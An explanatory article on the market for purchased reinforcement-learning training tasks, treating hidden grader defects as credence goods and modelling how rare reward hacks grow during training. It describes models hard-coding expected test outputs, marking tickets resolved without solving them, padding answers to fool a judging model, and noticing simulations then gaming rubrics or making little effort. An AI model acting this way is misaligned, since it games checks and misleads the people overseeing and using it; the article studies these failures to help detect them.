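# Hidden defects in purchased reinforcement learning tasks and the economics of credence goods

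## What a lab buys when it buys a training task

The companies that develop large AI models, usually called labs, train them in stages. A model first learns from a vast body of text. Later, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage uses tens of thousands of tasks, and labs buy many of them from outside vendors.

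A purchased training task can have defects that are hard to see. Its scoring program may reward wrong work, and the damage may appear only after long training, look like the lab's own mistake, or go unnoticed. Economists use the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality a buyer cannot judge at reasonable cost even after using them, such as car repairs and medical treatment. Whether training tasks are credence goods, and how that would affect prices, trust and a vendor's temptation to skimp on quality, depends on what exactly the vendor sells and who can inspect it.

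### How a task trains a model

A training task consists of a prompt, the software setting in which the model works, and a grader (many papers say "verifier"), which scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research institute Epoch AI in 2026. Their examples include a code repository with a bug to fix and a copy of the Airbnb website on which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Some graders are ordinary code, such as software tests. Others are language models that mark the work against a rubric, a list of criteria. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade, mentions rubrics with forty or fifty criteria for a single task, and some with more than a hundred.

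A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The training software runs several rollouts of the same task and compares their scores. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, a rollout's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight rollouts pass with a reward of 1 and five fail with 0, the average is 0.375, so before the division each pass has an advantage of 0.625 and each failure has one of −0.375. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in the passing rollouts more probable and those in the failing ones less probable.

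If all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Labs therefore want tasks that the model solves some of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

The update is also based only on the score. Suppose that seven rollouts attempt the task as intended and fail, while an eighth earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. The eighth rollout's advantage is 0.875, larger than that of any pass in the group above. This arithmetic helps to explain why the interviewees ranked robustness against reward hacking first among their quality criteria.

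### One task from order to release

In an invented example, a calendar library has a function that adds months to a date, and it crashes on "31 January plus one month" because there is no 31 February. The prompt asks for a fix. The vendor supplies the library, a reference solution that returns the last day of the shorter month, and a grader that runs the library's old tests plus a new one, which checks that 31 January 2027 plus one month gives 28 February 2027. The flaw is that one new test is too few. A patch that reduces every day above 28 to 28 will pass it, but will turn 31 March plus one month into 28 April instead of 30 April.

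The task does not exist yet when the lab orders it. According to 硅星人, buyers pay by the agreed task or project and can judge by samples and past deliveries. Only people at the vendor, the engineer who wrote the grader and whoever reviews it, could notice the missing tests at this point. One founder told Barber and Denain that this review takes "many many iterations to check against reward hacking", and a researcher wondered how anyone makes sure that contractors are not just using language models to do the work.

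The task then goes through an acceptance check. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the usual one for coding tasks, as applied in the public collection SWE-rebench. At least one test must fail before the reference solution is applied, every test that failed must pass afterwards, and nothing that worked before may break. Together with the other selection rules, this check left 21,336 tasks out of some 450,000 candidate code changes. The calendar task would still pass, because the check confirms that the grader accepts one right answer but tries no wrong ones. The lab may also run its current model on the task and find, say, a 30% pass rate, which looks ideal. A reviewer at the lab would have to open the passing rollouts to see the trick with the 28s, because the pass rate alone doesn't reveal it.

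In training, the calendar task is one of many, and its reward goes up as it would on a sound task. Anyone at the lab who reads rollouts can still catch the flaw, but reading is slow. Auriel's *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, a practitioner's guide to reading rollouts, allows around ninety minutes for ten. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At Auriel's pace, one person would need about 3,700 hours to read a single rollout from each.

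To evaluate a model, the lab uses a different set of tasks, which it keeps out of training. *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, by Niederman, Yang and Erdil of Mechanize, a company that builds and sells training tasks, describes the routine. For every model it releases, a lab may have hundreds of internal versions, and it scores them constantly to see whether the latest change helped. If the evaluation includes dates at the end of a month, a researcher may notice that the model handles them badly, but can't tell from the score which training task taught it to. The cause could also be the training recipe, meaning everything the lab chooses itself, from the starting model and the algorithm to the order of the tasks.

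A lab can narrow this down by ablation, which means training with and without one vendor's data and comparing the results. 硅星人 and Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) both report that Chinese labs now do this. But an ablation measures the effect of a whole delivery, and a delivery with one bad task in fifty may still improve the results.

After the model is released, the person best placed to notice the defect is a customer whose invoice falls due on the wrong day. That customer sees a bug in some code and has no reason to suspect a training task. For the complaint to reach the vendor, somebody at the lab would have to trace it to a habit of the model, trace that habit to one task among thousands, and find out which vendor sold the task.

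### The kinds of defect

Auriel W, who wrote the guide to reading rollouts, has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, and in 2026 published a list of faults that recur in the environments people build and pitch to labs. The list is based on experience and doesn't give frequencies. Most of the faults fall into four categories.

An accepted error is wrong work that the grader rewards as correct, like the trick with the 28s. In Auriel W's coding example, the model reads the tests and writes the expected outputs into the program. The program then passes every test but fails on real inputs. The same fault occurs outside coding. A grader for a customer support agent rewards the agent when a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved", so the agent learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem.

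The best public numbers on how common such holes are come from benchmarks, which are task collections for measuring models, not from purchased training tasks. *Veritas* (2026) tested benchmark graders by feeding them actual candidate solutions. In one coding benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with a piece of it removed. In another collection, a grader for gene analysis did not penalize wrongly included genes, so a model could guess extra genes without losing marks.

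A rejected success is the reverse case, in which the grader fails to reward correct work. In a variant of the calendar task, the vendor's reference solution treats February as always having 28 days, and the vendor generates the expected answers by running it. The expected answer for 31 January 2028 is therefore 28 February, even though 2028 is a leap year and the right answer is 29 February. The acceptance check passes because the solution and the test share the mistake. Every correct patch scores zero, so the task is easy to mistake for a valuable hard one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, identifies such shared mistakes as the leading cause when all four trial attempts at a task failed through no fault of the model.

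Perhaps more often, the tests require a detail that the prompt never mentioned. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) audited 2,265 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-Gym, a free public collection, and concluded that 1,091 of them, or 48%, reject correct work. For each of the 1,091, an AI model had to write an alternative fix and run it to show that the tests rejected it. AI models still had to judge whether the alternative was a reasonable reading of the prompt, and two model families agreed on 963 cases and disagreed on 128. The 48% figure is the closest thing to a public defect rate for training tasks. A vendor with paid reviewers may do much better than a free collection, but outsiders cannot tell.

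Much of Auriel W's list concerns unreliable software. For example, a mock customer database under heavy load returns data that is minutes old. A sales agent acts sensibly on that data, loses reward for it, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In other cases, the environment does not reset fully, so one rollout starts with state left over from the last. Or a call times out and returns a default value without an error, so the model never learns to retry. These faults are harder to notice than a crash because they produce a plausible score instead of an error message. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that if the failure rate is above 5%, the environment needs fixing before anyone changes the model. Graders can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* found one benchmark whose judging model changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

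Unrealistic data is the hardest of these to call a defect, because the task still works. If the customer records in a simulated office are all complete and neatly formatted, the trained model struggles with real ones that have typing errors and missing fields. Unrealistic data can also change how the model behaves during the task. In *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, Auriel, a practitioner, reports without measurements that gibberish emails in a simulated company can reveal to the model that it is in an exercise. It may then search the web for the answer, tailor its work to the rubric or make little effort.

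A lab often can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened, or whether anything has. In an example from the guide to reading rollouts, a model's patch for a bug with slashes in variable names passed all the tests the model had written but failed the reference tests. Either the patch was wrong or the reference tests were too narrow, and somebody has to read the rollout to find out.

### Who sells, and at what price

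Barber and Denain questioned people at startups that sell environments, at the leading labs and at smaller new labs, interviewing nine and getting written answers from nine more. Their sources are anonymous and some have a commercial interest, but buyers and sellers agreed on the main figures.

Older data firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to supply human-written answers and ratings, and now sell environments as well. They compete with specialist firms, of which Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Labs also build tasks in-house, partly to save the vendor's margin and partly to keep their priorities secret. A Scale AI researcher interviewed in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷* says every data firm faces a trade-off between full-time staff, who do better work but limit output, and a crowd of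 freelancers, who are flexible but whose individual work is harder to guarantee.

Labs also differ in how they buy. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment vendors and is often a new firm's first customer, while OpenAI spends more with fewer vendors. The Information reports that at some labs individual teams or even single researchers make their own deals, and that OpenAI has a central data team to handle them.

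| What the lab buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training task | usually $200 to $2,000; $20,000 in rare cases | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A contract | $300,000 to $500,000 in one account; often seven figures a quarter in another | Barber and Denain |
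| One record of user behaviour, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan | 硅星人 |
| One full record of a piece of office work, in China | about 10,000 yuan | 硅星人 |

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Exclusivity also leaves only one buyer to find a task's faults. Kourabi and Patel note that labs buy website copies once and reuse them for later models. A fault in a copy can therefore affect the training of those models too.

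Labs pay little for each training task because they need so many. They pay more for each evaluation task, according to Niederman and colleagues, because they run it repeatedly and researchers use the results to guide their work. One vendor estimates that a lab spends more on computing to train on a task than on the task itself.

Figures from later in 2026 show spending growing but don't include a newer price per task for American labs. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to a leaked financial document reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two thirds of its revenue goes to the experts it hires, and training tasks are only part of its business. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, the startup Plato raised $16 million in October to build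 simulated workplaces, and the training firm micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for the same purpose. Lawfare cites reporting that the six top Chinese labs spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that nobody has reported what share goes to reinforcement learning environments.

Vendors see little of what happens after delivery. A lab can use a task for reinforcement learning, for evaluation, or to collect successful rollouts that a model then learns to imitate. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers divided their use between reinforcement learning and collecting such rollouts, the founder said, "I think that would be pretty hard to answer." The use matters because, when a lab collects rollouts for imitation, a wrongly accepted rollout becomes an example for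 the model to copy, while a wrongly rejected one is only left out of the training data. Labs also rework what they buy. 硅星人 describes how a lab can turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying their form. After that, even a conscientious vendor could hardly trace a flaw to its effects.

Contracts between labs and task vendors are not public, so outsiders cannot say what counts as an acceptable delivery or how long a buyer has to complain. Neither side publishes defect rates for purchased tasks. There is also no public record of refunds, and it is not known whether labs ever get money back for a task that turns out to be broken months later. The press describes only one penalty, the loss of future business. 硅星人 and Z Finance both report that Chinese labs have blacklisted suppliers whose data did badly in ablations.

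## Search, experience and credence qualities, and which of them a training task has

A lab can blacklist a vendor only for faults it finds, so a vendor's temptation to skimp depends on when, if ever, the buyer can judge the goods. Economists have sorted goods on this basis since 1970, when Phillip Nelson separated search goods from experience goods. *Search And Experience Goods* (Leahy, 2005) restates Nelson's definitions, under which a buyer can determine the qualities of a search good before purchase but not those of an experience good. A coat is a search good because the buyer can try it on in the shop, while wine is an experience good because the buyer has to open the bottle to judge it.

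Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot evaluate even in normal use. Their typical example was repair work. A driver whose car runs again knows that the repair was sufficient, but not whether all of it was necessary. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) identifies two factors behind the problem. The customer lacks the expertise to assess what service is needed, and it is cheaper to get the diagnosis and the repair from the same firm. A mechanic who has already opened the engine can repair it at little extra cost, while a second opinion means paying someone to open it again.

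The terms search, experience and credence describe individual qualities better than whole goods. Leahy tested Nelson's ideas on newspaper advertising figures that grouped watches, which Nelson counted as experience goods, with jewellery and silverware, which are search goods. Leahy therefore had to run the comparison twice, counting the mixed category once as search goods and once as experience goods. Even a single watch can have all three kinds of quality. The buyer sees the dial in the shop and learns within weeks whether the watch keeps time, but may never learn what oil the maker used. A training task has at least as many qualities as a watch, and the lab discovers them at very different times.

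### Two meanings of "credence good"

Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) separate in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, the report of a large laboratory experiment. In one literature, the buyer doesn't know what she needs but can observe how much good the purchase did her, as with car repairs and medical treatment. We can call this sense "unknown need". In the other literature, the buyer knows what she wants but observes neither what she got nor the benefit from it. We can call this "unseen delivery", and the standard examples are organic food, tuna caught without harming dolphins, and electricity from low-emission plants. Dulleck and colleagues use the unknown-need sense, as does the main survey of the field, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006).

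Unseen delivery is the better fit for an ordinary order of training tasks. The lab knows that it wants, say, five hundred bug-fixing tasks that its model passes between 2% and 70% of the time, with graders that resist reward hacking, but it can't see whether each grader does resist it. The lab also usually knows more about its own needs than the vendor does, because the thing that would need diagnosing is the lab's own model. A mechanic can inspect a car and learn more about it than its owner knows, but a task vendor may never see the lab's unreleased model, and Barber and Denain found that vendors often don't know how a lab will use the tasks.

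The comparison with tuna is imperfect. The fishing method leaves no trace in the tin, but a flaw in a grader is in a file that the lab owns, and anyone who looks hard enough can find it. The work behind the grader is more like the fishing method. Identical files can result from very different work, so the lab can't tell from the file how many hours a reviewer spent trying to fool the grader, or whether the reviewer was the expert whom the vendor promised.

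When the vendor also gives advice, the buyer's problem is better described as not knowing what it needs. A young company with a failing AI sales agent might ask a data firm what is wrong, and the same firm might then identify the weakness and sell the tasks to fix it. The firm is then in the same position as a mechanic who diagnoses a fault and sells the repair. A large lab can also be unsure what it needs when it enters an unfamiliar field. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in office workflows, and one founder considered domain knowledge more important than machine learning skill for making tasks. A lab full of programmers may not know which steps in closing a company's monthly accounts a model should practise.

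Even for coding tasks, a lab also can't fully know how robust a grader needs to be. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a buyer values an experience good more with every increase in quality, whereas the value of a credence good whose buyer doesn't know what quality they need stops rising once the quality is sufficient. Robustness works like the credence good, at least within one training run, because extra tests add value only if the model would otherwise have found a hole in the grader. The robustness needed depends on the model's ability and the number of rollouts, so a grader that was good enough for last year's model may not be for this year's.

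### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use a car with a leaking cooler to explain the possible frauds. Some cars with this problem need a new cooler, and others need only a new gasket, a cheap seal. Suppose a gasket job costs the mechanic $50 and the customer $100, while a new cooler costs the mechanic $400 and the customer $600.

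In undertreatment, the car needs a cooler and gets a gasket. It runs for a few days and leaks again, so the customer has paid $100 for almost nothing. In overtreatment, the car needs a gasket and gets a cooler. It runs, but the mechanic has used an extra $350 of parts and labour for little or no benefit. In overcharging, the car gets the gasket it needs, but the bill lists a cooler. This wastes no parts, but it moves $500 from the customer to the mechanic, and customers who fear it may put off repairs they need.

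The most profitable fraud depends on what the customer can observe. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage that gets paid only if the car runs, which rules out undertreatment. If the customer can't see the repair, the garage earns most by fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler. At the prices above, it makes $550 this way, against $50 for honest work. Fitting the unnecessary cooler would cost it $350 more and add nothing to the bill. But if the customer asks for the replaced part, the garage can no longer bill for a cooler it didn't fit. The profitable fraud is then to fit a cooler the car doesn't need, with a margin of $200. Economists call a seller's obligation to deliver sufficient quality "liability", which prevents undertreatment, and a buyer's ability to check what the seller delivered "verifiability", which prevents overcharging.

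In the task market, undertreatment is a grader that the vendor has barely tested, like the one for the calendar library with its single new test. A basic model of credence goods sets the value of an insufficient treatment at zero, so the buyer loses the price. A lab can also lose the computing it spends on training, which Barber and Denain, citing an estimate by Mechanize, put at about $2,400 per task. A lab that trains on a worthless $1,000 task therefore loses about $3,400, before any harm to the model. The loss can be larger still if the task ruins a training run. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (2026), a list of faults by the Gemini practitioner Auriel Wright, describes broken environments that do this and are thrown away.

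Needless realism is the counterpart of the unnecessary cooler. Some office programs can only be operated through the screen, while others have an API, a channel through which software can send commands directly. If practice through the API would teach a model what it needs, a copy of the whole interface is overtreatment. The most elaborate copies cost about fifteen times as much as simple ones, so a vendor can gain by recommending them. The diagnosis is difficult, though, because too little realism also does harm. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about website copies that their makers had thrown together with AI and that were too buggy to use. The comparison with fraud holds only if the vendor recommended the extra realism, because a lab that demands it unprompted has misjudged its own needs.

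A vendor would be overcharging if it billed for expert review that it didn't do. According to Barber and Denain, labs pay the established data firms partly for their quality checks and supervision. One such check is the blind solve, in which a second expert attempts the task without seeing the solution, to show that a task the model always fails can be solved. If the second expert marks the check as passed without attempting the task, the lab has been overcharged by the fee for the check. If the task is in fact impossible, the lab also has a useless task.

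A researcher at one of the smaller labs asked Barber and Denain how a buyer can be sure that tasks "are actually verified", but no public case shows a task vendor charging for review it skipped. The evidence that sellers do such things comes from other trades. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review a field experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. They also describe undercover tests of Austrian computer repair shops, where the fraud was mostly billing for too many hours. A lab would also find hours of work the hardest item to check on a vendor's invoice.

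### Four hard cases

Vendors often deliver an environment as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. If the container crashes on starting, the lab will discover this within minutes. The defect is a search quality if it shows up in a sample before the lab has signed, and an experience quality if it shows up in a delivery the lab has already paid for. Some containers run perfectly on a reviewer's machine and fail only when a training run starts hundreds of copies at once. Wright lists race conditions, faults that depend on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. These may not recur when somebody looks for them, so a lab can own such an environment for a while before it learns what is wrong.

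Whether a task is too easy is a search quality, as long as the vendor allows a trial. The lab runs its model 64 times, and if the model passes every time, it has nothing to learn from the task. This depends on the model as well as the task, since a weaker model might still learn from it. Whether a task is too hard is less simple to classify. A model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail it 64 times in a row with probability 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. A buyer who sees no passes in such a trial therefore can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible, which is why careful buyers want the blind solve.

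A flaw is much harder to find if the grader accepts wrong work only once in 10,000 attempts. With 64 trial rollouts, the lab has a chance of 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, about 0.6%, of producing even one such error. For a 95% chance, it needs about 30,000 rollouts, and someone must then check the passes for wrong work. If the model passes 30% of the time, there are about 9,000 passes to read, which would take one person 1,350 hours at nine minutes each, the pace in Auriel's guide to reading rollouts. No lab will do that for a task that cost $2,000 at most. But an engineer who suspects the right kind of flaw might find it in ten minutes by reading the grader's code. The effort needed to find a flaw therefore depends heavily on the method, and random sampling is very inefficient for rare flaws.

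Missing the hole in this one task might not matter much. If the training run makes 640 attempts at the task, the chance that at least one exploits the hole is about 6%. But across a delivery of 10,000 tasks with the same rate of error, the lab should expect about 640 exploits, and the update rewards each one. This estimate assumes a constant rate of exploitation, which reinforcement learning tends to change. If training makes the trick more frequent, it may become common enough for the lab to notice, and then robustness is an experience quality. If the trick stays rare, the lab will probably never learn of it, and robustness remains a credence quality.

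Some tasks teach a habit that only users see. Wright's sales agent, which trained on stale customer data, learns to send friendly emails to prospects whenever it is in doubt and to avoid the sales pipeline, where the deals are. A sales manager who uses the finished model would notice after a few weeks that no deals move forward. The habit is therefore an experience quality of the model for the manager, but the defect behind it is a credence quality of the task for the lab. The lab's evaluations may not include a sales pipeline, and the manager will complain about the model, not the task. Spending more helps less here than with the rare error, because a lab can only buy an evaluation for a habit that somebody has already thought of.

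So whether a quality of a training task is a credence quality depends on the testing budget, and the task as a whole has no single label. Wilde (1981) reached a related result in *Information costs, duration of search, and turnover*. In that model of shoppers, whether quality is a search or an experience quality depends on the costs of search and inspection, the price of the good, and how price and quality vary across the market. Barzel, in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, illustrates the underlying problem with the example of an orange. Weighing it is easy and accurate, but buyers care about taste and juice, which are under the skin. A training task's pass rate is likewise easy to measure, but it doesn't directly measure the qualities buyers care about.

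The "at reasonable cost" part of the definition of a credence quality can also be quantified. A check is worth making if it costs less than p × d × L, where p is the chance that a task has the defect, d is the chance that the check finds it, and L is the loss avoided by finding it. Suppose 5% of tasks have a certain defect, a check finds half of the defects, and each discovery saves the $2,400 of computing. The lab should then pay up to 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,400, or $60, per task. An hour of an expert's time may cost more than that, so a defect that takes an expert an hour to find can stay hidden even from a sensible buyer. If the same defect could damage a valuable model, L is far larger and the hour is worth paying for. For the same reason, a lab may find a flaw in an evaluation task, which it uses repeatedly, but miss the same flaw in a training task.

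### The lab as an expert buyer

A lab employs highly skilled programmers who can read a grader line by line, so it can inspect what it buys more easily than a car owner can diagnose an engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that a customer who can make the diagnosis may face no credence problem. Evidence from other markets supports them. They cite a Swiss study in which an ordinary person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarize a field experiment in which undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens. Detours were about twice as long for passengers who said they didn't know the city as for apparent locals. When a passenger also seemed unfamiliar with the fares, the rate of overcharging rose from 6% to 22%.

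Sellers in these studies responded to what the buyer seemed to know. A vendor that expects the lab's engineers to open its files has a reason to remove any flaw that a competent reader would spot. AI models also make the files less work to read. In the SWE-Gym audit, they wrote the alternative fixes, which would have taken human programmers far longer. The objection is largely right for flaws that are visible in a grader's code, and it gets stronger as a competent reading takes less work.

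Labs are less able to judge a task by inspecting it when there is no code to read. If a language model marks the work against a rubric, the lab can read every criterion and still not know how the model will apply them to an odd answer. Programming skill also doesn't help much in checking a rubric for tax advice or gene analysis. Labs go to the large data firms partly because, as one founder told Barber and Denain, "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than the lab could hire. A lab with enough of the right experts to check every task might as well have them write the tasks.

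Partial expertise can even hurt the buyer. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report an experiment with German computer repair shops in which some undercover customers offered their own diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis doubled the price, while a correct one made no difference. By analogy, a lab that mistakenly tells its vendor that its model fails because the simulated offices aren't realistic enough gives the vendor an opportunity to sell it more realism. Even a lab with good programmers can't tell from reading the delivered file how many hours went into the grader.

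### A vendor that doesn't know either

In the standard models, the seller knows what the buyer needs. The mechanic looks at the cooler, sees that it is broken and decides whether to cheat. Liu and Ma (2022), in *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods*, note that most of the literature assumes a perfect diagnosis at no cost. But the engineer who wrote one test for the calendar library doesn't know about the trick with the 28s, and would probably have added another test if the idea had come up. If neither side knows about the hole, the vendor seems to have no secret to exploit.

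But the vendor does know how hard it looked. Finding holes takes effort that the lab can't observe. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard, in contrast to the hidden characteristics in Akerlof's market for lemons, where the seller of a used car already knows that it is bad. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside hidden effort in diagnosis because they consider it less specific to credence goods, but it is the central problem for training tasks.

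A smaller literature studies how experts diagnose a customer's problem. In *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014), by Bester and Dahm, diagnosis takes effort and may still be wrong, and the customer can observe neither the effort nor the result. Liu and Ma describe an earlier model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky in which a customer consults several experts. An expert who makes no effort can only guess, and two guesses will almost never agree when there are very many possible problems. Agreement between two experts is therefore evidence that both made the effort. In Liu and Ma's own model, the customer can see which instrument the expert uses but can't interpret the reading. A lab that receives only a finished task may not know which instrument the vendor used.

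The vendor's ignorance also changes how it can cheat. A mechanic with a perfect diagnosis can pick out the cars that need a cooler and fit a gasket instead. A vendor that hasn't looked for holes doesn't know which graders have them, so it can't choose to sell those. It can only spend less on review, either across the whole delivery or on the tasks it expects the lab to inspect least. It can do this without lying about any particular grader. But it does know whether an expert reviewed the tasks, so it is lying if it says one did when nobody did.

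Suppose, for illustration, that a careful vendor leaves a hole in 2% of its graders and a careless one in 20%. A lab picks 20 tasks from a delivery and tests them thoroughly enough to find every hole in them. It will find no holes about 1% of the time if the vendor is careless and 67% of the time if the vendor is careful, so it learns a good deal about the vendor from only a few tasks. If the lab can afford only a quick check that finds one hole in ten, it will find none 67% of the time with the careless vendor and 96% of the time with the careful one. A clean result then adds little to what the lab already knew. Like robustness, care is therefore a credence quality at a small budget and much less of one at a large budget, and the lab can measure it without finding every hole in the delivery.

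The vendor's managers may not know whether the tasks are sound either. If the vendor pays freelancers to write and review tasks, it has to judge whether they really tried to break the graders or let a language model fill in the review form. The vendor is then buying a credence good itself, and may promise careful review in good faith even if the reviewers were careless.

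## Defects that appear only after long training

Reviewers who honestly try to break a grader can still miss a flaw that the model later finds during training. They see a limited number of attempts from a model that has never been rewarded for exploiting the flaw. During training, the model makes far more attempts, and whenever one exploits the flaw, the update makes the model more likely to exploit it again.

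### Why inspection misses what training finds

Take again a flaw that the model stumbles on once in 10,000 attempts. If the lab reads 1,000 rollouts before training, the chance that none of them exploits the flaw is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Now suppose that the vendor built 1,000 tasks from one template, all with the same flaw, and that the training software makes 64 attempts at each. About six of these 64,000 attempts will exploit the flaw, and the chance that none does is below 0.2%. These numbers are illustrative and treat every attempt as independent. Because the tasks share a template, however, an engineer who finds the flaw in one grader can repair all 1,000.

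Six exploits in 64,000 attempts can affect the model more than six typical rollouts, because a rollout has a larger advantage when it is the only one in its group to pass than when many pass. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation widens the gap. If one rollout in a group of 64 passes, its advantage after the division is about 7.9. If half the group passes, each pass has an advantage of 1. This helps the model learn from a rare correct solution to a hard task, but it reinforces a rare exploit just as strongly. The push towards an exploit is therefore strongest on tasks that the model otherwise fails.

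### How a rare trick takes over

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 attempts initially uses an exploit, so its odds (the number of attempts that use it divided by the number that don't) start at 1 to 9,999. If each training step raises the odds by 10%, they are 1.1ᵗ/9,999 after t steps.

| Training step | Attempts that exploit the flaw | Chance that 1,000 rollouts contain no exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 90% |
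| 24 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 48 | just under 1% | less than 0.01% |
| 74 | 10% | practically zero |
| 97 | 51% | practically zero |
| 120 | 90% | practically zero |

Fewer than one attempt in a hundred exploits the flaw during the first 48 steps, but more than half do by step 97. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, so someone who tracks only the share of hacked attempts will miss the early growth. Making the flaw harder to find helps little: if the model initially found it once in 100,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000, the whole process would start only about 24 steps later. Reading the same number of rollouts is far more likely to reveal the flaw at step 48 than before training, so a lab that has time to read 1,000 rollouts should not read them all at the start.

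The steady 10% is an assumption. In a simple model of learning, the odds of a behaviour grow by a constant factor at each step if it keeps earning more than the alternatives by the same margin. Real training is more erratic, because nothing pushes the model towards the exploit in a step where no rollout uses it, and the exploit's margin shrinks if the model gets better at solving the tasks honestly.

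Experiments on coding tasks show a similar pattern. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack, which is step 97 in the table above. In one setting, a model could pass by writing the answers to a few visible example tests into its program. Before training, this was much rarer than programs that passed the examples but were simply wrong, yet it took over during training. Deng and colleagues also found that the initial hacking rate predicts onset poorly, since onset also depends on the training recipe.

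### Growth on rubric graders

The most detailed measurements of growing exploitation come from research on graders that apply a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data firm Scale AI (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions, with its rubric score as the reward. They trained it twice in each field, changing only the language model that applied the rubric. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical and 76% of science judgments. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

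Every 25 training steps, a panel of three models checked the rubric criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit, judging the same answers. A credit counted as incorrect only if all three models rejected it. Under the weak grader, the share of incorrect new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

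Testing the weak grader before training would have made its defects look milder. On the untrained model's answers, about 10% of the grader's medical judgments gave credit that the panel's majority refused. This figure is not directly comparable with the 39% and 65%, because it covers all judgments and they cover only new credits. But new credits show what the model is currently learning to do, and an error rate measured before training gives little information about them.

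The training reward peaked at or very near the end of every run. But on HealthBench, an outside medical test, the model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A lab that watched only the reward would have mistaken this decline for progress.

The weak grader's errors were common from the start, so the study doesn't show a one-in-10,000 flaw emerging during training. Part of the rise may also have come from the model running out of real improvements, which would make a larger share of its new credits undeserved. The decline on HealthBench is better evidence that the training did harm.

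The kinds of error also barely changed during training. In about a third of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, for example, the criterion had several required parts and the answer was missing one. A lab that studied the grader's early mistakes could therefore have predicted what the model would exploit, though not how often.

With the same rubrics, the weak grader gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one. A vendor that sells a rubric may not control which model the lab uses to apply it. The rubric could pass every check with an expensive grader and then fail in training because the lab switched to a cheaper one.

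### An exploit found during training on Gaia2

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaia2* a flaw that they found because they trained against the grader. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta that places a model in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference list. It requires an exact match for details such as an email's identifier and uses a language model to judge free text.

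When Froger and colleagues used the grader as a reward, the model learned to exploit an early version of it on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final answer. The model filled its answers with increasingly complex text, which caused the judging model to approve them by mistake. Adding a general check on the style of the answer stopped this.

They also tested the grader on 450 hand-labelled rollouts, and 99% of those it accepted were correct. That is excellent, but 450 rollouts are too few to rule out rare exploits. The repair was easier than it would be for a purchased task, because the same team had built the grader, ran the training and could read the rollouts. A lab that buys its graders has to find the flaw in a vendor's work, then repair the grader or send it back.

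### When a stronger model meets an old grader

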